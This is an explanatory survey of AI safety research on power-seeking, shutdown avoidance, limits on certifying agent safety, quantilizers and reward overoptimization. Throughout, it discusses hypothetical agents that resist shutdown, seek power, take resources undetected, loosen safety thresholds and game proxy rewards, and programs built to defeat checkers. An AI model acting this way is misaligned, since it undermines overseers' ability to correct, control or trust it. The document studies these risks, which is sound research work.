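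Thorstad objects that the designer chooses how much weight each region gets. If the region where people live has a large weight, the agent moves resources into it. The agent is then not indifferent to that region, but the added resources are good for people only if the agent values the right things there. An agent that wants as many bits as possible in one state would rearrange a heavily weighted region more thoroughly than any other. Choosing the weights therefore doesn't solve the problem of the imperfect proxy.

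### Possible goals and the goals that training produces

In the example, nine in ten possible goals favour avoiding shutdown, but the theorem doesn't show that a trained agent has a nine-in-ten chance of having such a goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, which makes some goals much more likely than others. The goals in the example fall into ten groups, according to which of the ten states they rank highest. If training makes the group that favours shutdown 81 times as likely as each other group, nine agents in ten accept shutdown.

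Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that a capable system with reasonable training data is unlikely to end up with a random rearrangement of good values. He likens this to his own choice when an old lady needs help crossing the street. He could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and most ways of shuffling his values among these options favour a crime. He is still unlikely to commit one, because his values came from his upbringing rather than a random shuffle.

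Some people who worry about future systems agree with this. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal document at the AI company Anthropic, describes most current large language models as "pretty well aligned". Training clearly doesn't produce goals at random, though it may still produce bad ones.

Thorstad's *Dreamland* example shows a further weakness in counting. It replaces the shutdown state with a large set of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave the set. If there are 91 of them and nine states outside, then by the same count 91 goals in 100 favour Dreamland. A defender of the theorem could accept this, but then it would be easy to make agents harmless. Or the defender could reply that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same. In that case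 the number of states is little guide to what the agent prefers, and this applies to the original nine states too. The second reply is more plausible, and it means that "nine in ten" depends partly on how the modeller divides up the world.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives an argument for survival that doesn't depend on counting states. It compares the sets of prospects that different choices leave open, where a prospect is the probability of each final outcome. A destroyed agent has only one prospect left. With some idealisation, a surviving agent could get the same prospect by doing nothing, and it also has other options. So for an agent that cares only about outcomes, survival is at least as good as shutdown whatever its goal is, and adding sheep-counting states to the world doesn't change this.

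The idealisation matters in practice. Owners may react differently to an idle agent that has refused to shut down than to one that has complied, so doing nothing may no longer lead to the same outcome. The argument also does not cover an agent that values compliance for its own sake, or one whose designers have made it indifferent to shutdown.

### When power predicts behaviour

Tarsney examines how much truth there is in the idea of instrumental convergence. He assumes an agent that maximises the expected value of its goal, and he treats the goal as random in a weak sense. No outcome is more likely than another to be the favourite, no goal is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything. If one choice leaves open every prospect that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If a choice extends the available prospects in every direction, the agent is practically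 certain to choose it. Money, energy and computing power come close to doing this because they help with almost any task.

Most real choices close off some prospects and open others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can predict what a random agent prefers in every such case. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One choice lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other choice lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one is certain to get an outcome it likes if it makes the first choice, and has an 11/12 chance if it makes the second. An agent that is happy with only one outcome has a 1/9 chance of getting it with the first choice and a 1/4 chance with the second. Which choice gives the agent more useful power therefore depends on its goal.

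This limitation matters less when an agent could gain almost complete control. Such control is useful for nearly any goal because it lets the agent bring about nearly any outcome. Most such agents would therefore be tempted to seek it, unless they already expected a very good outcome or would have to give up too much in the attempt. Tarsney contrasts this with a world of many competing agents, where pursuing power is risky and no agent can hope to control everything. In such a world, convergence might be little help in predicting what agents will do.

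He leaves open how often an agent would try to gain power when the attempt might fail. The nine-in-ten example can give a rough idea if we assume that rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a failed attempt to resist still ends in shutdown and lowers the agent's reward by a further 0.1.

| Chance that resistance succeeds | Share of goals for which resisting is best |
|---|---|
| 90% | 89% |
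| 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 3.5% |

The goals are the same in every row, and only the agent's chance of success changes. An agent that accepts shutdown when it has little chance of preventing it might therefore resist once it becomes more capable. These figures still assume that all goals are equally likely, so they show how ability affects the choice but don't forecast what a real system would do.

An agent can also gain power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings and would all give way if anyone suggested something else. Each has complete power over the order, and nobody loses anything. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person's power would reduce another's. The threat to people thus depends on how far an agent's goal conflicts with theirs and whether it defers to them.

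### Useful power and catastrophic power

Thorstad's main objection is that Bostrom's thesis fails to distinguish between claims of very different strength. Power may help an agent achieve its goals without the agent pursuing it. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An agent may also pursue some power without pursuing so much that humanity permanently loses control, just as very few people who want a salary want to rule the world.

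The theorem about shutdown doesn't close this gap. Thorstad accepts that resistance to shutdown is an important part of the wider argument, because it would answer the suggestion that people could switch off an agent that was trying to take control. But such resistance doesn't show that the agent would try to take control. An agent could stay on to drink green tea or save the whales, to use two of Thorstad's examples. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow adds that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

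Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, finds some convergence even among rational agents whose desires are chosen at random. They lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving their current desires. The second tendency is a problem for anyone who hopes to correct an agent's goal later, even if the agent does not seek power over people.

Thorstad argues that the catastrophic claim follows only if an agent's goal is wrong in a particular way. The agent might give far too little weight to people's loss of control, or value something else so highly that it outweighs that loss. Valuing green tea slightly too much, for example, wouldn't be enough. He grants that some faulty goals will arise in training and go undetected, but he sees no good argument that the faults will be this severe.

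He supports this with a small test in which he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, because its aim was to save lives. This shows that a badly worded instruction need not lead to a monstrous plan. The test is weak evidence about an agent that has large resources and a score to maximise, since describing the right action is easier than choosing it when a worse one would score higher. Thorstad's 2024 paper itself separates moral understanding from moral motivation. Bostrom also allows for this gap, since he defines intelligence as skill in prediction, planning and choosing means, which an agent could have without caring about morality.

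The bank example also depends on the agent having scruples that compete with its desire for money. The grid agent has none if it is scored only on outages and test results. People's loss of control doesn't matter to such an agent unless it affects the score, so whether the agent stops at a harmless amount of power depends on how much gaining more would improve the score and what the agent would risk by trying. Thorstad's objection is much more persuasive when applied to a language model trained on human writing than to an agent that strictly maximises a narrow proxy.

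### What training on long tasks might select

Training could favour power-seeking even if few of the initial goals do. Suppose developers train an agent to run a simulated business for a year and reward it for profit. Attempts that build cash and computing capacity early will usually earn more, so training makes this behaviour more common. In a simple model, each round of training multiplies the odds of a strategy by its relative success. If 1% of attempts start by gathering resources and these do 20% better than the rest, about half of all attempts will do so after 25 rounds, and about 99% after 50.

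This gives a reason to expect some power-seeking that doesn't depend on goals being random. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how the behaviour could become more general. A network learns to plan towards internally represented goals, which then apply in a much wider range of situations than those in training. If the goals are also faulty, they could lead to unwanted power-seeking after deployment. According to *what misalignment looks like as capabilities scale*, good goals must generalise well enough to stop an agent from adopting power-seeking strategies that it works out would be useful, and this becomes harder as its reasoning improves.

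Thorstad expects broader training to have the opposite effect. Many standard examples of faulty generalisation involve simple agents, such as one that learned to collect keys when it was supposed to open chests. A system that has learned from text on nearly every subject can explain why hoarding the keys is a mistake. Training tasks are also still far shorter than the years an ambitious plan would need to succeed, so training may teach agents to seek quick rewards instead. This second reason for doubt will weaken if developers move to longer tasks.

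If developers notice and penalise an agent for taking resources without permission, training can also make that behaviour rarer. But if they penalise only the cases they notice, training favours agents that take resources undetected. The outcome therefore depends on how well developers can see what the agent is doing, as well as on how useful the resources are. And an agent could learn to build up a simulated company's cash without learning to want control over people.

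### How much of the general case survives

The claim that most possible goals favour staying switched on holds for agents that care about the long-run future and choose their actions by outcomes alone. Tarsney's version is more secure than the nine-in-ten count because it doesn't depend on how a modeller divides the world into states. But neither version is enough to show that catastrophe is probable. That requires evidence about which goals training produces, how much weight those goals give to people's control, and how likely an attempt to take power would be to succeed.

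Thorstad and Tarsney disagree less than their titles suggest. Thorstad concludes that current theorems give no strong direct support to the argument for catastrophe, but he doesn't claim to show that AI agents will be safe. Tarsney finds a "non-trivial grain of truth" in instrumental convergence and doesn't claim that real agents will have random goals. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. Checking a very capable agent's goal before deploying it is justified even if no one has shown that most goals are dangerous.

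Carlsmith's wider argument also doesn't depend on the theorems, because in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* he deliberately avoids relying on agents that maximise a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. The argument requires only that some deployed agents have seriously faulty goals and a real opportunity to gain power. This assumes less than the claim that most possible agents tend to seek power, but the evidence for it has to come from the systems developers actually build.

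## Proofs that no general test can certify an agent as safe

No test can correctly classify every agent as safe or unsafe. The reason goes back to a theorem from the 1930s about ordinary computer programs. The information bound on fixed goals depends on how hard it is to describe what people want, but this limit applies even if everyone agrees on exactly what the agent must not do.

### The halting problem

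Some programs finish and others run forever. The *halting problem* is to work out which a program will do from its text and its input. Running the program isn't enough, because waiting can confirm that it finishes but never that it won't. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compares this to watching a kettle to see whether it will boil.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a checker that always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write a contrary program, which takes the text of any program and runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If the answer is yes, the contrary program runs forever, and if the answer is no, it stops. When the contrary program receives its own text, it does the opposite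 of what the checker predicts, so the checker is wrong about it.

Many programs are still easy to predict, such as one that prints a sentence and finishes. The theorem means only that every checker fails on some program, either by answering wrongly or by never answering.

### A puzzle followed by harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses this to prove a result about harm. A program could search for the solution to a puzzle and do something harmful if it ever finds one. The search itself is harmless, so the program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A test that correctly judged every program of this kind would also determine, for any search, whether it ends, which Turing proved impossible.

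The program can be short and easy to read. Pérez-Acle's example goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is that no such number exists. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸, but certifying the program as safe would require a proof of the conjecture. If someone proves it, this program can be certified, but the same difficulty will remain for programs built on other open problems.

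Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully contain a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than the most gifted humans. They assume that it must be able to run any program, and that at least one operation available to it harms people. They accept that some programs are predictable. In practice, they write, a test for harm would at best have an arbitrarily small but nonzero error rate, which is a much milder claim than their title, "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained."

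### What a checker can confirm

Pérez-Acle studies a gatekeeper that reads each program an AI assistant writes and decides whether it may run. For example, the gatekeeper might have to decide whether a program on the power grid will ever loosen a safety threshold. Each decision needs a *certificate*, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

Every violation of a prohibition has a certificate, meaning evidence that can be checked. If the software loosens a threshold at step 5,000, the number 5,000 is a certificate, because anyone can run the software for that many steps and see the violation. Compliance is harder to establish, since a million steps without a violation don't rule out one at the next step. Some safe programs also have certificates. For example, a program with no instruction for changing thresholds can't change them. But any system of certificates that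 covers all the safe programs also covers some unsafe ones.

Two other kinds of rule also have no system of certificates that covers every violation. The first requires that a program's published output not depend on a secret. If the output pauses in one run and continues in another, an observer can't tell whether the first run has ended or is just slow. The second requires that a program eventually answer every request. An unanswered request may still get an answer later, and past answers don't show whether the next request will get one.

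More generally, Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm a fact about a program's visible behaviour only if a finite record settles it. He therefore advises requiring something the program visibly does, such as calling an audit procedure before it writes any data. A machine can confirm that the program did this. But the program could call the audit procedure and then cause harm, so the checkable rule may be weaker than the one people wanted.

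Even a longer rulebook can't certify every safe program. Given any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the rulebook can't certify. This program searches the rulebook for a certificate of its own safety and acts unsafely if it finds one. No such certificate can exist, because the rulebook would then have certified an unsafe program. The search therefore never ends, and the program never acts unsafely. Anyone who trusts the rulebook can conclude from this argument that the program is safe, even though the rulebook can't certify it. The limit applies to each fixed rulebook, and other evidence may show that a program is safe when one rulebook can't.

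### Time limits and approved lists

If the software can run for at most an hour, the gatekeeper can test it by running an isolated copy for an hour on the same inputs and checking whether it loosens a threshold. Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper can be right about every such program in much less time. The proof uses another contrary program, which runs the gatekeeper on its own code and, if it gets an answer before the hour is up, does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts.

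Limited memory also makes checking possible in principle, because the program must eventually repeat itself or stop. This is little help in practice, since a program with 300 bits of memory can be in about 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Blocking a forbidden operation when a program attempts it is often easier than predicting whether the program will attempt it. The electricity company could add a separate check that rejects any threshold value outside a safe range, whatever the software tries to do.

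A gatekeeper also needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse, so it doesn't have to judge every program. Several systems already work roughly this way. The eBPF verifier admits extensions to the core of an operating system only if it can prove them safe. In *proof-carrying code*, each program arrives with a proof that a simple checker can verify. However, such a gatekeeper rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle tested a crude rule, which admits only programs with no forbidden operation anywhere, on every possible program in a set of very small models. The rule admitted 71.9% of the safe programs with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

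Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions to find out how often ordinary programs are unsafe. Only 1.6% were. A test that ran each program for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions. Running them for 16 steps reduced this to 2.9%, and 32 steps reduced it to 0.2%. With 64 steps, the test missed two unsafe programs in the whole collection, and with 128 or more it missed none.

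However long it ran, the test for leaks also wrongly rejected some programs that kept the secret, between 0.03% and 0.37% depending on program length. At the longest time limits, every wrongly rejected program published the same endless sequence in both of its runs but at different speeds, so one run was always ahead when the test stopped.

The results were very different for programs built to defeat a test. The Goldbach program passed at every limit up to a million steps. Pérez-Acle also took seven checkers that were faster than running a program in full and built a contrary program against each. Every checker was wrong every time about the program built against it. Random programs are a poor guide to what a capable agent might write, because an agent with something to hide could delay a violation on purpose.

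### Agents that change themselves

Suppose the company has verified today's version of its grid agent, and the agent then rewrites its own code. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) treats self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its next version. The paper proves that, for a broad class of such rules, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the next version will have the same status, safe or unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can certify in advance that a verified property will survive the next change unless the system's behavior has stopped changing.

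This conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem alone. In the paper's example, the property is that a program answers every input, and after the change it can answer only one. Anyone who knows today's version has the property can be sure the next version won't. The only hard part is checking today's version, and the conclusion assumes someone has already done that.

A different example does support a version of the conclusion. Suppose the current version of an agent only prints the text of a puzzle, while the next version searches for a solution and does harm if it finds one. The current version is plainly safe, but no general test can determine whether the next one is.

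Even so, people could build an agent that stays safe as it modifies itself. They could let it switch to a new version only after a separate program, which the agent can't alter, has checked a proof that the new version is safe. If the first version is safe and the proofs rest on correct assumptions, every later version is safe too. The agent could keep changing indefinitely without anyone having to predict what it would become. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that limiting the permitted changes can take a system outside the theorem's scope, but also rules out some self-improvement. An agent that must supply proofs has to give up safe changes whose proofs are too complex. Gumbau Mezquita also concedes that the paper's results don't show that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

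Gumbau Mezquita argues that a second AI system can't solve the problem by supervising the first. A supervisor able to follow everything a general agent does would have to be just as general, so it would need a supervisor of its own. A proof checker is an exception, because it can be short and fixed even if finding the proof took a very capable system. But it can check only properties that someone has stated precisely.

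In 2025, Melo and colleagues proposed avoiding undecidability by building agents only from finite machines that are certain to halt. Gumbau Mezquita replies that an algorithm can check any one such machine, though perhaps not in a reasonable time, but that no algorithm can certify a property across all possible finite machines. An agent that rewrites itself might turn into any of them. This reply is convincing if the agent can keep adding memory. If its memory is fixed, the agent remains a single finite machine however often it rewrites its code, and the remaining obstacle is how long checking would take.

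### Goals of unlimited length

Even an agent that never changes can violate a uniform guarantee, meaning a guarantee that it will achieve every goal at least some fixed fraction as often as the best possible agent would. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect agent violates any such guarantee if goals can be arbitrarily long. They take one goal that the agent achieves imperfectly and construct a longer goal, which is to achieve the first one many times in a row. Small shortfalls then multiply, as they did for the agent that could ask a mentor for help. An agent that is 99.9% as likely as the best one to succeed once is less than half as likely to succeed 693 times in a row.

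The proof covers agents whose choice of action depends only on the goal and the current state. Failure here means missing the goal, which may be harmless. For example, a grid agent that stopped after 600 repairs and called an engineer would fail. An agent that completed every task it received could still do great damage. Limiting the length of the goals also makes the guarantee possible again. With at most 100 repetitions, the same agent could still be about 90% as likely to succeed as the best one.

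Lu and colleagues suggest certifying the steps at which an agent predicts its environment accurately, and planning long tasks around those steps. This requires reliable data on how the environment responds. In a maze with 625 positions, their agent consistently fetched a key and opened a door when both were at certified steps. When it had to reach a pen and paper at uncertified steps, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. The electricity company could use this kind of certification to learn where its agent is competent, but not whether the agent's goal is good.

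### Certifying every agent and building one

The theorems about safety show that for every test there is some program the test can't handle. They don't show that any one agent defeats every test, let alone that every useful agent does. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but there is still a proof of Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, engineers have proved that particular operating systems work as specified.

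A designer has an advantage over someone who must test any program they are given, because the designer can choose a program that is easy to reason about and abandon any design whose safety is too hard to prove.

Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this would help with a superintelligence. Existing methods of proof work only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not be so restricted. The CSER researchers reply that people could build even a very capable AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want to solve aren't arbitrary. They add that a person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but chooses steps that serve some purpose.

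That reply is less convincing for a coding agent, whose job is to write and run new programs. But the ability to run any program isn't enough to make safety uncheckable, because the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues also requires that the program be able to carry out a harmful operation. If a computer has no connection to the grid's thresholds, software on it can't change them, whatever it computes. Engineers can establish this by examining the connections, without analysing the software. A useful agent needs some connection to the world, so the guarantee has to cover what passes through that connection, as the lock on the thresholds does.

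This approach works best for harms that people can describe as specific operations. An agent that could only send messages might still persuade an engineer to loosen the thresholds, and harmful persuasion is much harder to define in a way that a checker could recognise. Pérez-Acle acknowledges that the forbidden operation in the theorems is a specified event and not a model of harm. CSER also grants in its reply that the consequences of complex programs may be very hard to predict in practice.

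Today's agents are particularly hard to verify because the network at their core is trained rather than assembled from verified parts. For now, designers have a much better chance of verifying the external restrictions on the network than the network itself.

### Are safe policies too rare to find?

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) makes the stronger claim that training can't find a safe policy at all. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, and there may be billions of them. Yao's theorem is that the safe settings of these parameters have *measure zero*, meaning they take up no volume in the space of all settings, just as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper.

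Even if this were true, it wouldn't rule out finding a safe setting. A dart thrown at random has zero probability of landing exactly on a given line, but a search that keeps moving towards the line can get arbitrarily close. Yao calculates that random sampling would take an astronomical number of attempts, but training adjusts the parameters in response to errors rather than sampling at random. Yao has a further theorem that training paths almost never meet the safe set, but it relies on an axiom that the set is thin enough to miss, and it treats training as a typical path through the space rather than one that people have aimed at safety.

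The proof of measure zero also has a gap. It uses a safety margin that varies continuously with the parameters. Suppose a car brakes when an obstacle comes within a set distance, and any setting above 30 metres is safe. A setting of 40 metres is safe, and so is every setting from 35 to 45. In the same way, if a network's margin is above the required level, small enough changes to its parameters keep it above that level, so the safe settings around it have nonzero volume. Yao's argument that an arbitrarily small change can make a policy unsafe works only for policies exactly at the limit. The proof doesn't establish that every safe network in an open world is at that limit, though this may be true.

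In Yao's own experiment, however, 0.372% of 50,000 random policies of a simple kind had less than a 1% probability of causing a hazard. That standard is much looser than perfect safety, but random search alone would meet it about once in 270 tries.

Yao's claim that safety is hard to check is better supported. If a policy responds to a list of yes-or-no inputs, proving it safe for every combination is *coNP-complete*, which means that no fast method works for all policies unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. With 100 inputs, trying every combination at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Particular policies may still be easy to check, and Yao accepts that limiting what a system can do could make guarantees possible.

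Yao defends the focus on worst cases by arguing that a capable agent will seek out the rare situations where safeguards fail. That is a good reason to demand safety on every input. But the theorem also considers the worst possible policy, and a designer can choose a better one. The company can't make that choice when an untrusted agent writes the program. Its gatekeeper can then refuse whatever it can't verify, but many of the programs it refuses will be safe. In Pérez-Acle's five-state models, the crude rule refused more than half of the safe programs.

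## Pursuing the same goal less hard

If the electricity company can neither perfect its agent's score nor certify the agent, it could keep the flawed score and make the agent pursue it less hard. An agent that searches only a little for ways to reduce outages will mostly find ordinary ones, such as fixing a bug that keeps tripping a breaker. It would have to search longer to discover that editing the simulator improves its score even more. However, it is hard to know how much searching is too much.

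### A theorem about moderate pressure

Marklund and colleagues prove that a limit of this kind can help, in a theorem they call "Goldilocks' Law". Their agent starts from a base policy P₀, which picks at random among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. The agent can move towards policies with a higher proxy reward, but it pays a penalty for leaving P₀. It chooses the mixture of policies P that maximises

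λ × (expected proxy reward under P) − KL(P ‖ P₀).

KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between two mixtures of policies, and λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent follows the base policy. At higher values it multiplies each policy's base probability by e^(λ × proxy reward), then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the base policy is split evenly between two policies with proxy rewards of 0.6 and 0.4. The agent picks the first 55% of the time at λ = 1 and almost always at λ = 50.

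According to the theorem, a proxy can be useful even if it contains very little information about the true reward. For any positive limit on that information, there is a proxy within the limit and a positive λ at which the agent does better on average than the base policy. This requires the policies in the base mixture to sometimes differ in how good they really are. For example, the company's engineers might have several maintenance schedules that look equally sensible, but one suits this grid better. If all the schedules were always equally good, the agent would gain nothing by preferring one.

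The proof uses a proxy equal to the true reward multiplied by a small factor, plus random noise. It shows that the average result improves as soon as λ rises above zero, at an initial rate equal to that factor times the average variance in true reward among the base policies. For example, if two equally likely policies have true rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, the variance is 0.01. With a factor of 0.1, setting λ to 0.1 improves the average result by about 0.0001. The theorem guarantees only a gain of this kind.

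The theorem also doesn't tell the company how to set λ. Marklund and colleagues choose the proxy as well as λ in their proof, so the result isn't guaranteed to hold for the company's own proxy. A proxy that ranked the base policies in reverse order would do harm even at a very low λ. The theorem doesn't give the best λ either, or the value at which the result becomes worse than the base policy's. Calculating either would require the true reward, which nobody could write down. In the case Marklund and colleagues have in mind, all policies look equally good at the start, so the base mixture includes every policy. Raising λ without limit then gives the perfect maximiser of their first theorem.

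### Goals with a ceiling

The company could instead limit the goal itself, by giving the agent no further reward once outages fall to two a month. This makes some extreme gambles unappealing. An agent with an unlimited goal would give up a guaranteed good result for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a result 10,000 times as good, but an agent whose reward stopped at the good result would keep the guaranteed one.

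But an agent with a capped goal still maximizes its chance of reaching the cap. If real repairs have a 95% chance of reaching it and loosening the safety thresholds has a 99.9% chance, the agent loosens the thresholds. It also still has a reason to avoid being switched off before then.

Forethought, a research group, proposes a softer ceiling, under which each further gain is worth less to the agent than the last. If a result's value to the agent grew with the square root of its size, the gamble above would be worth only a tenth as much as the certain result. But the agent would still loosen the thresholds, because doing so slightly improves its chances without requiring an unlikely gamble.

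A *satisficer* accepts any plan that is good enough, such as one with a 90% chance of meeting the target. Making the honest repairs and loosening the thresholds both qualify, and so might handing the job to an unlimited helper. The rule gives the agent no reason to prefer the repairs, so safety depends on how the agent chooses among acceptable plans.

### Choosing at random from the better options

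Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* (2016) makes this choice using a base policy, such as the way human engineers act. It ranks the actions the base policy might take by their expected score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random, with the same relative probabilities as the base policy. This favours actions that get results but are also familiar. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the research institute where Taylor worked, describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

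The attraction is a guarantee that holds even if nobody knows what harm to look for. Let γ(a) be the probability that the base policy takes action a, and let c(a) be the harm that the action does, which is zero or more. The quantilizer discards most actions and makes the rest at most 1/q times as likely as before, so its probability P(a) is never more than γ(a)/q. Multiplying by the harm and adding up over all actions gives

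Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base policy. Taylor also proves that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. All the harm could come from a single action, so a rule that keeps this guarantee for every possible harm can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does. A quantilizer achieves the highest expected score by making the highest-scoring actions as likely as that limit allows.

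Even a low limit on the risk of each choice can allow a high total risk when an agent makes many choices. Suppose the engineers' way of working has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster per choice, and q is 1%. The agent's risk is then at most one in 10,000 per choice. An agent at that limit has a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster over 10,000 independent choices, compared with 1% for the engineers.

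Quantilizing protects even less when the harm comes from a combination of choices. For example, switching off an alarm and loosening a threshold might each be harmless alone but disastrous together. If the agent quantilizes each choice separately with q at 1%, each action can become 100 times as likely, so the combination can become 10,000 times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

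The agent could avoid this by quantilizing once over a complete plan, which keeps the multiplier at 100 however the parts interact. But it would lose most of the benefit. If the scores of 10,000 separate choices are independent and follow a bell curve, picking from the top 1% each time raises the average score per choice by 2.67 standard deviations. Picking from the top 1% of complete plans raises it by only 0.027, because good and bad choices within a plan largely cancel out.

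The comparison with the base policy also depends on what people leave out of the score. *when to use quantilization* assumes that designers may forget some failures but not the mistakes they often make themselves. That is reasonable for dramatic mistakes, but less so for habits that nobody in the company recognises as bad. According to Ryan Carey's *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (2019), quantilizing has the best guarantee when the demonstrations are adequate and the proxy overestimates performance. When the proxy underestimates performance, either plain imitation or plain optimisation does better.

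The penalty in Goldilocks' Law protects much less well against rare disasters than a quantilizer does, because KL divergence is an average and a rare action contributes little to it. Suppose again that the base risk is one in a million, and that the agent must keep its divergence to at most 1, measured with natural logarithms. If the disastrous action scores highly enough, the agent can raise the risk to about 9.5% within that limit. A quantilizer with the same divergence has a q of 37%, and can raise the risk to at most 2.7 in a million.

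Developers can get a bound like the quantilizer's from a language model through *best-of-n sampling*, in which they generate n responses and use the one with the highest proxy score. A response can't be chosen unless it is among the n samples, so it is at most n times as likely to be used as it would be if the model generated only one. This works for moderate values of n. Training a network to behave as a quantilizer is harder, and Forethought calls it an open problem.

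### What happens as pressure rises

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimisation pressure on language models. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against the proxies, using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, and tracked the score the gold model gave it.

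The gold score rose at first and later fell, even though the proxy score continued to rise. Two formulas fitted the results well, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to each case:

- best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The gold score peaks at d = α/2β under the first formula and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Under the second, it falls back to its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

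Random error in the proxy wouldn't cause this fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, and both followed bell curves, harder selection would still raise the gold score, though by less than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to unusual responses, for which the proxy no longer predicts the gold score well. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

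These experiments offer limited help in deciding how far to let a model move from its starting point. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-n sampling for a similar effect, so a safe distance for one method may be wrong for the other. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings. More encouragingly, a language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. But neither model could deliberately manipulate its proxy, and the formulas may fail for models that can.

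Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that adjust a language model directly from people's preferences. They used GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for the true reward and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Correcting for the length of answers didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

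The pattern is common outside language models but not universal. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested agents in small simulated worlds such as grids and branching trees. They paired true rewards with proxies ranging from nearly identical to unrelated, and gradually increased how hard the agents optimised the proxy. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward ended below its peak. In the rest, optimising the proxy hardest also produced the highest true reward. The percentage depends on how they generated the worlds and proxies, so it doesn't estimate how often a real proxy would fail.

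Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall geometrically. Each reward corresponds to a direction, and the possible policies form a solid with flat faces. An agent that moves in the proxy's direction usually gains true reward at first too, since the two directions are similar. When the agent reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, which may reduce the true reward. They derive a rule for stopping the agent before this can happen. The rule needs an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards, and a cautious limit may stop an agent that would have continued to improve.

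### Setting the limit from evidence

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases the limit on the correlation, r, between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. A designer can at least estimate r, and the company could do so by asking experts to judge a sample of its engineers' past work. The paper defines reward hacking as optimising a correlated proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy.

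Their method penalises the agent for reaching unusual situations as well as for taking unusual actions. It measures the difference with the *chi-squared divergence* (χ²), which reacts much more strongly than KL when a rare event becomes common. The guarantee follows from splitting the proxy into a part that moves with the true reward and an error that is uncorrelated with it under the base policy. A new policy can shift the average of this error by at most √χ² of its standard deviations. With both rewards measured in standard deviations, this gives

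true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the corresponding penalty strength as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), so a poorly correlated proxy needs a stronger penalty.

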